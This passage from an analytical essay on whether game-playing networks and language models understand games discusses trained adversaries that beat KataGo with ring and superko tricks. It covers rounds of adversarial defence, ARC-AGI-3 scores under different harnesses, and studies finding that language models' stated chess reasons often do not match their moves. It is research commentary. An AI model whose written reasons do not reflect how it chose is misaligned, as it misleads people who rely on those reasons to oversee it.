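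Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a player this weak should win almost no games against either program, and its search still modelled its opponent as KataGo. People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat almost anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 tries per move as well. Other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

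To find where the network goes wrong, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in two positions that differ by a single stone. The ring is complete in one position and open in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. A later version of KataGo, which had trained on ring positions, differed from the older one in much the same channels. These channels are therefore worth investigating, but the differences do not establish that they cause the misjudgement. To test that, someone would have to copy their activations from one position into the other and check whether the network's evaluation changes accordingly, as researchers did with channel 118 in Leela Zero.

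### Counting round a loop

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in an online discussion in 2023. Each layer of a network like KataGo's passes information only between neighbouring crossings, so the network has to count a long group's liberties by passing partial counts from stone to stone. A stone in a horizontal line might receive "three liberties to the east", add one of its own, and pass "four" to its western neighbour. Each stone then adds the counts from both sides to its own liberties. The total is correct if the group is a line or branches like a tree.

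In a ring, the counts never reach an end. Suppose that a ring of twenty stones has five liberties, each touching one stone. For a stone with no liberties of its own, the count arriving from each side has gone all the way round after twenty steps and is five, so the stone's total is ten. After forty steps, the total is twenty. A network with 80 layers has room for four full circuits. If an opposing stone replaces one stone of the ring, the counts stop there and the double counting disappears.

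A program can avoid the mistake by remembering which stones it has already counted. Wu points out that programmers easily forget this step, and their code then works on trees but fails on loops. A network would also have to learn to keep track of the stones, and training rarely requires it. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, but a few layers can process each one as a whole. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt come up in fewer than one game in a thousand.

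The network may be double-counting eyes rather than liberties. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. If the network counts one eye twice around the ring, it will evaluate the group as permanently safe. That would fit KataGo's confidence better than an overcount of liberties, since a group with many liberties can still be captured.

Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions. KataGo's misjudgement goes away when he breaks the ring, even if the stones inside remain surrounded, and it does not matter whether the ring's liberties are mostly inside or outside. The test is well designed because it changes the suspected cause and keeps the obvious alternatives fixed. It shows that the closed ring matters, but not that KataGo counts anything twice. Wu was over 70% confident in the general picture and said he had no direct confirmation.

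### Nine rounds of repairs

If KataGo fails only because rings are rare, it should improve with practice. In December 2022, its developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version limited to 32 search steps per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo. The adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 tries, again by capturing a ring, though in a slightly different way. Tseng and colleagues later tested newer versions of KataGo and two defences of their own.

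| Defence | New attack | KataGo's tries per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, to May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against new adversaries | Ring with a very small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds against new adversaries | Long ring, many stones in atari | 512 | 81% |
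| Different kind of network | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round defence, the researchers alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and trained the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. With a modest amount of search, KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against. The final version also beat all the earlier adversaries, but it lost to new ones. The adversary that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power used for its opponent. More search cut that adversary's win rate to 4% at 4,096 tries. The defences made attacks less reliable and increased the computing power they required, but none taught KataGo to handle rings in general.

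The repeated failures tell us more than the first. To a human player, the new rings are minor variations on the old one and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo played as if they were new problems. If it had learned from the practice positions what rings have in common, a smaller group inside the ring should have made no difference.

For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network, in which information travels from neighbour to neighbour, with a vision transformer, in which it can travel between any two parts of the board in a single layer. On Wu's account, such a network should be less likely to count in circles. The transformer reached the level of top professionals with 32,768 tries per move, but it misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board. Passing messages between neighbours therefore cannot be the only cause of the error. This does not contradict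 Wu, who had said beforehand that he did not know how a transformer would do.

Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself may never encounter positions that expose its weaknesses. But in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Tai-Lin Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two ten-block networks without self-play, on a million games between strong human players. One network was purely convolutional, and the other had transformer blocks in place of three of the convolutional ones. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, they put the probability of a successful attack at 70.4% for the convolutional network and 23.9% for the one with transformer blocks. The convolutional network was thus vulnerable without self-play, though a network of this size may simply be weak. The most plausible cause common to all these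 cases is that large rings rarely occur in the games the networks learn from, whoever plays them.

The mixed network also recognised ladders more accurately, 80.0% of the time instead of 59.2%, so a way to carry information across the board seems to help with both problems. But 24 fixed games are a lenient test, and KataGo's defences also did well against existing attacks.

KataGo has since moved to transformers. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, announced experimental support for training them, and networks of this type later came out. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, says in *Transformers are here* that the new networks make fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That claim is about typical games, and testing whether the networks understand rings any better requires playing them against an adversary trained to beat them.

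### A rule that almost never matters

Tseng and colleagues found one attack that does not involve a ring and comes close to a change of rules. Go's superko rule forbids players from recreating an earlier position of the whole board, since otherwise some captures could repeat forever. In the new attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It then needs to capture one stone back, but superko forbids the recapture, and a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life. The adversary won 91% of its games this way against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 tries per move.

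The same arrangement of stones turns up in ordinary games after a different order of moves, and there the recapture is legal and the sacrifice does no harm. KataGo, unlike Leela Zero, takes the rules as an input, so one can switch between versions of the superko rule and run the network again. In these positions its outputs do not change, even though it also has an input that marks moves forbidden by superko. It evaluates the familiar shape as if the rule were irrelevant, which is true in nearly every other position.

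This is a clear but minor case of the network following habit instead of the rule. The mistake becomes visible within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudged rings. A test also has to include positions where superko makes a difference, because a network that ignored the rule completely would appear to have mastered it on a random sample of Go positions.

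### Chess from a shuffled start

Dennett discussed Bobby Fischer's version of chess, which shuffles the back row. It is now called Chess960, after the number of starting arrangements it allows. The pieces move as usual, and controlling the centre or attacking an exposed king is still a good idea.

Lomasov and colleagues used Chess960 to test a transformer with 270 million weights that plays without search. The network has a rating of 2750 in ordinary chess, which is grandmaster level. They write that it drops "closer to amateur level" in Chess960, but they give no rating. That would be a much larger drop than one would expect from human grandmasters, who have to think for themselves from the first move but keep most of their skill.

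They also tested whether the network still represents ideas that people use. They trained probes on ordinary positions for six ideas, then applied them to 240 positions from strong Chess960 games, which experts had labelled. One of the ideas is the knight outpost, a square where enemy pawns cannot drive a knight away. These are the results for concept vectors, the most accurate of their three methods:

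| Idea | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing pawns on the king's side | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing pawns on the queen's side | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop in the probes' accuracy in Chess960 as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than on abstract understanding. But in their own results, accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points across the three methods and six ideas, and by more than ten in only four of the eighteen comparisons. One method lost almost no accuracy on control of the centre. The probes could still detect in Chess960 most of what they detected in ordinary chess.

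The drop may also have more to do with the probes than with the network. A probe trained on ordinary chess can rely on features that often accompany an outpost there, such as a castled king, and will then do worse when the king stands elsewhere, even if the network represents outposts perfectly. The two sets of positions also come from different sources. Lomasov and colleagues did train new probes on Chess960 alone, and these were often even less accurate, which they take as a sign that such positions are harder for the network to parse. But they had only forty positions per idea, and a probe with 1,024 weights can fit that many by chance. Running the same probes on the raw board would help test this explanation, because a similar drop there would have nothing to do with what the network understands.

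The fall in playing strength is therefore the better evidence, even though no figure is given for it, because it does not depend on a probe. But it doesn't show which ideas failed. The network could represent an outpost correctly and still fail to use it well, much as the network in the forgotten puzzles found the winning move and played another. One could test the network on Chess960 positions from late in the game, when the pieces have left their unusual starting squares. If it plays those as well as ordinary positions, its weakness lies in the opening and is little evidence about its general grasp of chess.

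### Breakout with a higher paddle

Researchers ran such tests on video games before they ran them on Go or chess networks as strong as today's. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle at the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), a post by the AI company Vicarious, describes an agent trained with A3C, then one of the best methods of learning by trial and error. The agent reached expert scores but failed when the company raised the paddle or added an extra wall. A person who understood that paddles bounce balls would hardly need to relearn the game after such changes.

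The post presents this as an argument for the company's own method, the Schema Network, which learns small rules of cause and effect, such as how a ball's speed changes when it meets a brick. It gives these average scores for a similar test with Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at aliens and shelters behind bunkers:

| Version of the game | A3C | Schema Network | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
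| Original | 44.2 | 46.5 | −8.7 |
| One alien | 6.9 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| Two aliens | 6.1 | 10.7 | 0.6 |
| Bunkers 3% higher | 34.5 | 45.4 | −9.2 |

Low scores are expected with one or two aliens because there is less to shoot at, so the right comparison is with the random player. With one alien, A3C did no better than random moves. The bunker result is the most damaging, because raising the bunkers by 3% changes nothing a player needs to know, yet A3C lost more than a fifth of its score.

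The test did not compare the methods on equal terms. A3C learned from the pixels on the screen, whereas the Schema Network received a list of objects and their positions. Vicarious reports that giving A3C the objects improved it only a little. A higher paddle also leaves less time to react, and nobody measured how people did on the changed games.

Vicarious concluded that agents of this kind only map what is on the screen to a response. It argued that solving new Sokoban puzzles requires a model of the game that supports reasoning both forwards and backwards. It was half right about Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their network does extend its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, but it learned to do so by trial and error, and networks trained that way do solve new levels. The brittleness of one agent in 2017 was good evidence about that agent, but not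 about every agent that trial and error can produce.

### People fail too

People also depend on familiar arrangements. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, a master placed about sixteen pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Later studies found that masters keep an advantage on random boards, but a much smaller one.

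Nobody says that a chess master who struggles to remember random boards has only memorised patterns and never understood chess, and rightly, because the experiment measured memory. Someone would surely say it of a network with the same difficulty. The master can still work out from the way the pieces move whether White can win the queen on a random board, but more slowly than he could in a familiar kind of position.

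KataGo can also check a position more slowly by searching, but its network guides the search here, as it does with ladders. When the network strongly predicts that the ring is safe, the search is unlikely to explore its capture. A person who suspects trouble can count the liberties one by one, but KataGo's search did not reliably provide an equivalent check, even with ten million tries per move.

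A better argument for the machine is that no one has frozen a grandmaster and trained an opponent against him over millions of games. In the discussion of Wu's hypothesis, another participant imagined doing this to a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and doubted that a win would belong to the person who ran the training. Every player may have a blind spot that such an opponent would find, so it is unfair to count KataGo's first defeat by a trained adversary as proof that it lacks something all people have. It is fairer to compare how well people and KataGo learn from the trick. An amateur who has seen it can recognise it in other shapes, while KataGo was still losing to new versions of it after more than a year of practice.

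### A lack or only a limit?

Every kind of understanding has limits. The program EQUATION, which predicts how objects fall from Newton's laws, gets feathers wrong because it ignores air resistance, but it still understands something about falling. A failure is merely a limit if it comes from a new influence that the system's model was not meant to cover. KataGo's failure with the ring involves no new influence. The ring has liberties and eyes like any other group, and the same rule decides whether it lives, so a system that had that rule would not need separate training on rings.

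A program can play badly for reasons unrelated to its understanding of the game. In earlier release notes, KataGo's developers warn that the standard networks play "extremely poorly and nonsensically" on boards well above 25 by 25. The program also crashed on large boards, and the developers' best guess was that some activations grew too large for the computer's number format. The bad play may have a similar cause. It could also suggest that the networks never understood Go, since a ladder works the same way on a board of any size, but one would first have to rule out the numerical problem, for instance by repeating the calculation with more precise numbers.

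The ring failure looks like a specific lack of understanding. KataGo does not have a general rule for whether a group is safe. It has a substitute that gives the right answer for groups of nearly every shape, including many it has never seen, so the substitute is not a table of remembered positions. The defeat does not contradict the narrower claim that KataGo can judge groups without large loops, but that claim is unconvincing if it is made only after the defeat.

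How much this weakness matters depends on who chooses the positions. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". A player who uses KataGo to review ordinary games will see a dangerous ring perhaps once in a thousand games and can nearly always trust the program's evaluations, but an opponent who knows about the ring can try to create one from the first move.

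## Language models that play unfamiliar games and give reasons

Leela Zero cannot take up a new game, and neither it nor KataGo can explain a move. General language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text. They can attempt any game that someone can describe in words or numbers, and they can try to explain their moves. Researchers can therefore watch one work out a game it has never practised, and compare its explanations of rules and moves with how it plays.

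### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to test how well a system copes with something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games contain no words or familiar symbols and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and bouncing. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player discovered in the earlier ones. It is like having to discover liberties, atari and ladders in Go by putting down stones and watching what happens.

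The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level that a model completes, it gets

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions it took and h is the number a typical person took on a first attempt. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that never finishes gets nothing. A cap slightly above 1 keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating. Later levels count for more, so that in a game with five levels the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. Thinking is free, because only actions count.

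The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. The foundation dropped games that didn't meet this standard. The typical attempt, successful or not, lasted about seven minutes. The human figure h is roughly the median among those who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. A model that matches h does as well as a typical successful beginner, which is probably better than a typical beginner.

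When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% on the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses for official tests. A model would get about the same score if it finished the first level of four games as efficiently as people do and completed no other levels. The first published figures, reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, used a stricter human baseline and put the best model at 0.37%.

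Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the figures for the models of the next few months, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the jump in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September result.

| Model | Developer | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (at release) | Anthropic | 0.50% |
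| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Anthropic | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | OpenAI | 62.7% |

On the same day, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Which system worked out the games?

The two figures come from two harnesses, the programs that pass the game to the model and the model's actions back. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses older material when the conversation gets long. The model's weights are the same in both cases. ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before answering:

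| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra did worse at low reasoning effort than with no reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which remains available to it later. With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting made little difference.

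TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The objection is right. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives Sol's score as 38.3% when its reasoning is kept. The 38.3% and 7.8% may not be directly comparable either, since 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, while the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions a tripling.

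TNW's title goes too far, though. The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games, and the reasoning it preserves is the model's own. OpenAI's conversation features seem to count as part of the system under Freeborn's rule, since they run automatically in normal use. The people who set the human baseline also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier. The 99.9% figure is more relevant to whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game. The 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all face the same conditions.

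The gap may reflect how well Astra understands the games, but we can't tell from the scores alone. A person who understands a game can usually write its rules in a few lines, and could keep playing from those lines and the current screen if she lost her other memories. If Astra loses more than a third of its score when it has only its notes, perhaps much of what it relies on is not a compact rule. But a player in the middle of a new game also needs half-tested guesses and a record of what has failed. These are hard to write down briefly, so the loss could also come from leaving them out of the notes.

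Other harnesses make it harder to tell whether the model or the people who built the harness understood the game. Researchers at Duke University built one while working on three of the public games. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 0% without it and 97.1% with it on a variant of another game, but 0% both with and without it on a further game. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as evidence that engineered harnesses add human intelligence that doesn't carry over to new games. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, later said he accepts general settings that any customer can use but not harnesses made for the benchmark. This distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because Duke's harness also helped the model, mostly by letting it search its own history with computer code.

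### What the model writes down about a game

ARC Prize bases its interpretation on how Astra played as well as on its scores. It reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, written in a shorthand it invented as it played. In one game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" stood for changes to two coloured mechanisms in a fixed order. In a separate trial, where Astra could write and run programs, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It began with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and for the patrols, and wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened.

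A program that predicts where a patrol will be, and that the player uses to choose a path, does more than record past screens. It resembles what Freeborn requires of an internal model, except that anyone can read it. The notes are weaker evidence, because a note can describe a rule correctly without affecting the next action, just as a probe can find information that a model doesn't use. A researcher could test this by replacing a true rule in the notes with a false one and seeing whether Astra's play changed to match.

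With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than models, even once models could finish the games. Some of the earlier human advantage may have come from seeing the grid rather than from better reasoning. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark on discovering game rules, converted the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games into short strings of text, and people's advantage in efficiency did not reappear. The conversions were inexact because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial.

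It is also unclear how new the games are to the latest models. The private games are new, but their format has been public since ARC Prize released three sample games in July 2025, and a company could train a model on thousands of similar ones. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour numbering in its reasoning without having been given it.

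The Decoder describes a similar doubt about Claude Opus 5. Guanghan Ning tested it on his own private set of puzzle games and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. On one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. A player who can state hidden rules before acting has recognised them rather than discovered them through play. This isn't a fault, since a chess master does the same with a familiar opening, but it doesn't show that the player can learn a new game. Ning thinks the results fit training on games of this genre, though they cannot show what data Anthropic used.

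ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. This limitation matters less when the question is whether a system understands games, because Go also has fixed rules and a definite goal. A larger limitation is that nobody has trained an opponent to find positions where Astra's models of these games go wrong, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

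### Correct definitions and failed applications

A teacher who hears a pupil correctly define a ladder in Go, including the ladder breaker, will usually assume that the pupil can recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether that assumption holds for language models. Its title refers to the sham villages that the Russian minister Potemkin is said to have put up to impress Catherine the Great. The study asked seven models to define 32 concepts, then to use each concept by classifying examples, producing an example and editing one.

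The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They failed much more often when applying the concepts they had defined correctly, and this was true of every model and subject. The study calls such a failure a potemkin. It also describes a stricter entrance test, in which a model must define the concept and classify several examples correctly before answering ten more questions. For ladders, a researcher would include a breaker in half of those examples.

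The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may fail less often. The result still undermines a way of judging understanding that works well with people. Queloz and Beckmann warned that the usual signs of understanding occur together in people but may not in machines, and in this result one of them did not match the rest.

Suppose a language model explains that a ladder is a chase in which every attacking move is an atari, and that the ladder fails if the fleeing group reaches a friendly stone on its path. Someone then gives the model the position around E4 as a list of stones, including the white stone at Q15, and asks for Black's move. The model plays F4 and says that the ladder captures the white group. White runs, connects to Q15 and escapes.

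On the mastery standard, the model does not understand this ladder, and a few more failures of the same kind would show that it does not understand ladders. On Brandom's version, it earns some credit for drawing the right conclusions in conversation, but its move was also a conclusion, and it was wrong. The explanatory standard is harder to apply. The model can answer questions that nobody can put to Leela Zero, such as what would happen if diagonal neighbours counted as liberties, and it may answer them well. But its reason for F4 is false in this position, as its own definition implies. On the compression standard, the definition is a short rule that covers every ladder, but it has not replaced whatever the model uses to choose moves.

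The internal-model standard gives no verdict until someone finds out what went wrong. A researcher can ask the model three things in separate conversations:

1. Where are the white stones? If the model leaves out Q15, it has lost track of the board, and its grasp of ladders may be fine.
2. What are the next forty-two moves if Black starts with F4? If it lists Q15 but goes wrong in the chase, it has the rule without a reliable way to apply it.
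3. Does this ladder work? If it says no and still plays F4 when asked for a move, the information exists but does not decide the move, much as in the forgotten chess puzzles.

None of the answers would matter to Searle. The case fits his view, since the model uses the word "ladder" fluently but the word does not seem to be connected with the stones. But it would not prove his general claim, because he would also deny that a model understood if it always applied its definition correctly.

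A human beginner who has just learned the definition of a ladder can also overlook a stone eleven lines away. We would say that she knows what a ladder is but cannot yet read one, and we would expect her to see the problem once somebody pointed at Q15. So one blunder is only weak evidence that a model doesn't know what a ladder is. The evidence is stronger if the model fails again after the same hint, or if it blunders in positions where no person who could define a ladder would.

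### Do the reasons fit the move?

Chess offers a way to check explanations, because a good explanation should point to a particular move. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, had language models solve 200 endgame puzzles and explain their choices. She removed every mention of the move from each explanation, then gave the explanation and the position to another language model. If the explanation describes what is good about the move, the second model should be able to identify the move.

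When GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from OpenAI, both wrote and read the explanations, it identified the chosen move 38% to 40% of the time. It arrived at the puzzle's correct solution from them only 6% to 9% of the time. With two other models as readers, the share of chosen moves they identified fell to between 6% and 10%. Parfenova then ran controls with those two readers on 50 of the puzzles:

| What the reader received | Llama 3.3 identified the move | Qwen3 identified the move |
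|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation, moves removed | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Once the move itself was removed, the explanations added almost nothing to what readers could get from the position alone, and the small gains could be due to chance. The controls did not include GPT-4.1-mini as a reader, so its result of 38% to 40% may only reflect a tendency to pick the same move when given the same position again, regardless of the explanation.

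Familiar chess terms made explanations more convincing without making the moves better. When GPT-4.1-mini explained its moves in rook endings, the reader could identify the chosen move from 52% of the explanations that mentioned an idea typical of such endings, compared with 40% of the others. But the chosen move was correct in 9% of the cases where the explanation mentioned such an idea, compared with 14% of the others.

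These models were weak players. GPT-4.1-mini's moves were legal only about half the time, and the readers often failed to name a move at all. An explanation can hardly describe a good plan if the player had none, and a poor reader may miss one that the explanation does describe. The experiment shows that such models write fluent chess commentary that contains little information about the position, but a strong player's explanations might be more informative.

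Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) come closer to testing that in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to beat the leading open-source reasoning models at chess, and compared two ways of preparing it for a final stage of trial-and-error learning. Learning to name the best move directly led to the strongest play, but during the final stage the model began to write reasoning that did not fit the move it then chose. When it learned from sequences of several moves instead, it ended up playing about as well, and its reasoning agreed with its moves.

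Two models can have nearly the same record while only one gives reasons that match its play. Someone judging them by results would miss this difference, and someone judging by how sensible their reasoning sounded might miss it too. The difference came from the training data, so the mismatch is not inevitable in language models. Agreement between reasoning and move is still only a minimum requirement, since a model could choose a move first and then write reasoning to fit it.

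### Reasons as causes

That possibility is the main objection to using stated reasons as evidence. Language models are trained on a great deal of commentary by people explaining their moves. A model can write a plausible comment on F4 from the position, the move and what commentators say about similar moves, without any information about how it arrived at F4. The comment would therefore sound much the same whether the model had read out the ladder, recognised a shape or guessed. Parfenova cites earlier studies in which models did justify answers after the fact without mentioning what had influenced them.

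The usual reply is that people also give inaccurate reasons for their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but when asked why, they talked about quality and none mentioned position. Dennett made a similar point about Kasparov, who could not say how his good moves came to him. Few chess masters would understand chess if giving inaccurate reasons ruled out understanding.

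The reply answers anyone who demands that a machine report its own workings correctly, but it does not make the machine's reasons good evidence of understanding. When a Go professional explains a move, we trust that she understands it partly because people who explain moves well nearly always play well, even if they are wrong about what went through their heads. The potemkin results suggest that this connection was much weaker in the language models of 2025. We can often accept a professional's explanation without seeing her play, but we need to check such a model's play as well.

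A model's written reasons can cause it to choose F4 only if it writes them before choosing, because it produces each word from the words already there, including its own. If it writes out the chase as far as Q15 before picking a move, the written chase may serve the same purpose as a player's reading. A researcher can test this by editing the text so that Q15 is empty and letting the model continue. If it now starts the ladder, the written chase influenced the move.

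Such a test needs a control, because irrelevant text can influence moves too. Parfenova had another model, Qwen2.5, rank all the legal moves in 50 puzzles. Given only the position, the model ranked the correct move among its top three in 42% of cases. When she added a short explanation from a different puzzle, this fell to 26%. A change of move after an edit is therefore convincing only if the move changes in the way the edit implies, and if equally large edits to irrelevant sentences don't have the same effect.

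The ARC-AGI-3 results are a crude experiment of the same type. Astra scores far lower with the standard harness, which discards its private reasoning between requests, than with the Provider Adapter, which preserves it. The adapter also changes how the model handles long conversations, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference, but some of that reasoning very probably affects what Astra does next. In the runs that reached 99.9%, OpenAI's system passed the reasoning along in a form that ARC Prize and other outsiders cannot read. The notes that ARC Prize quotes come instead from runs with the standard harness.
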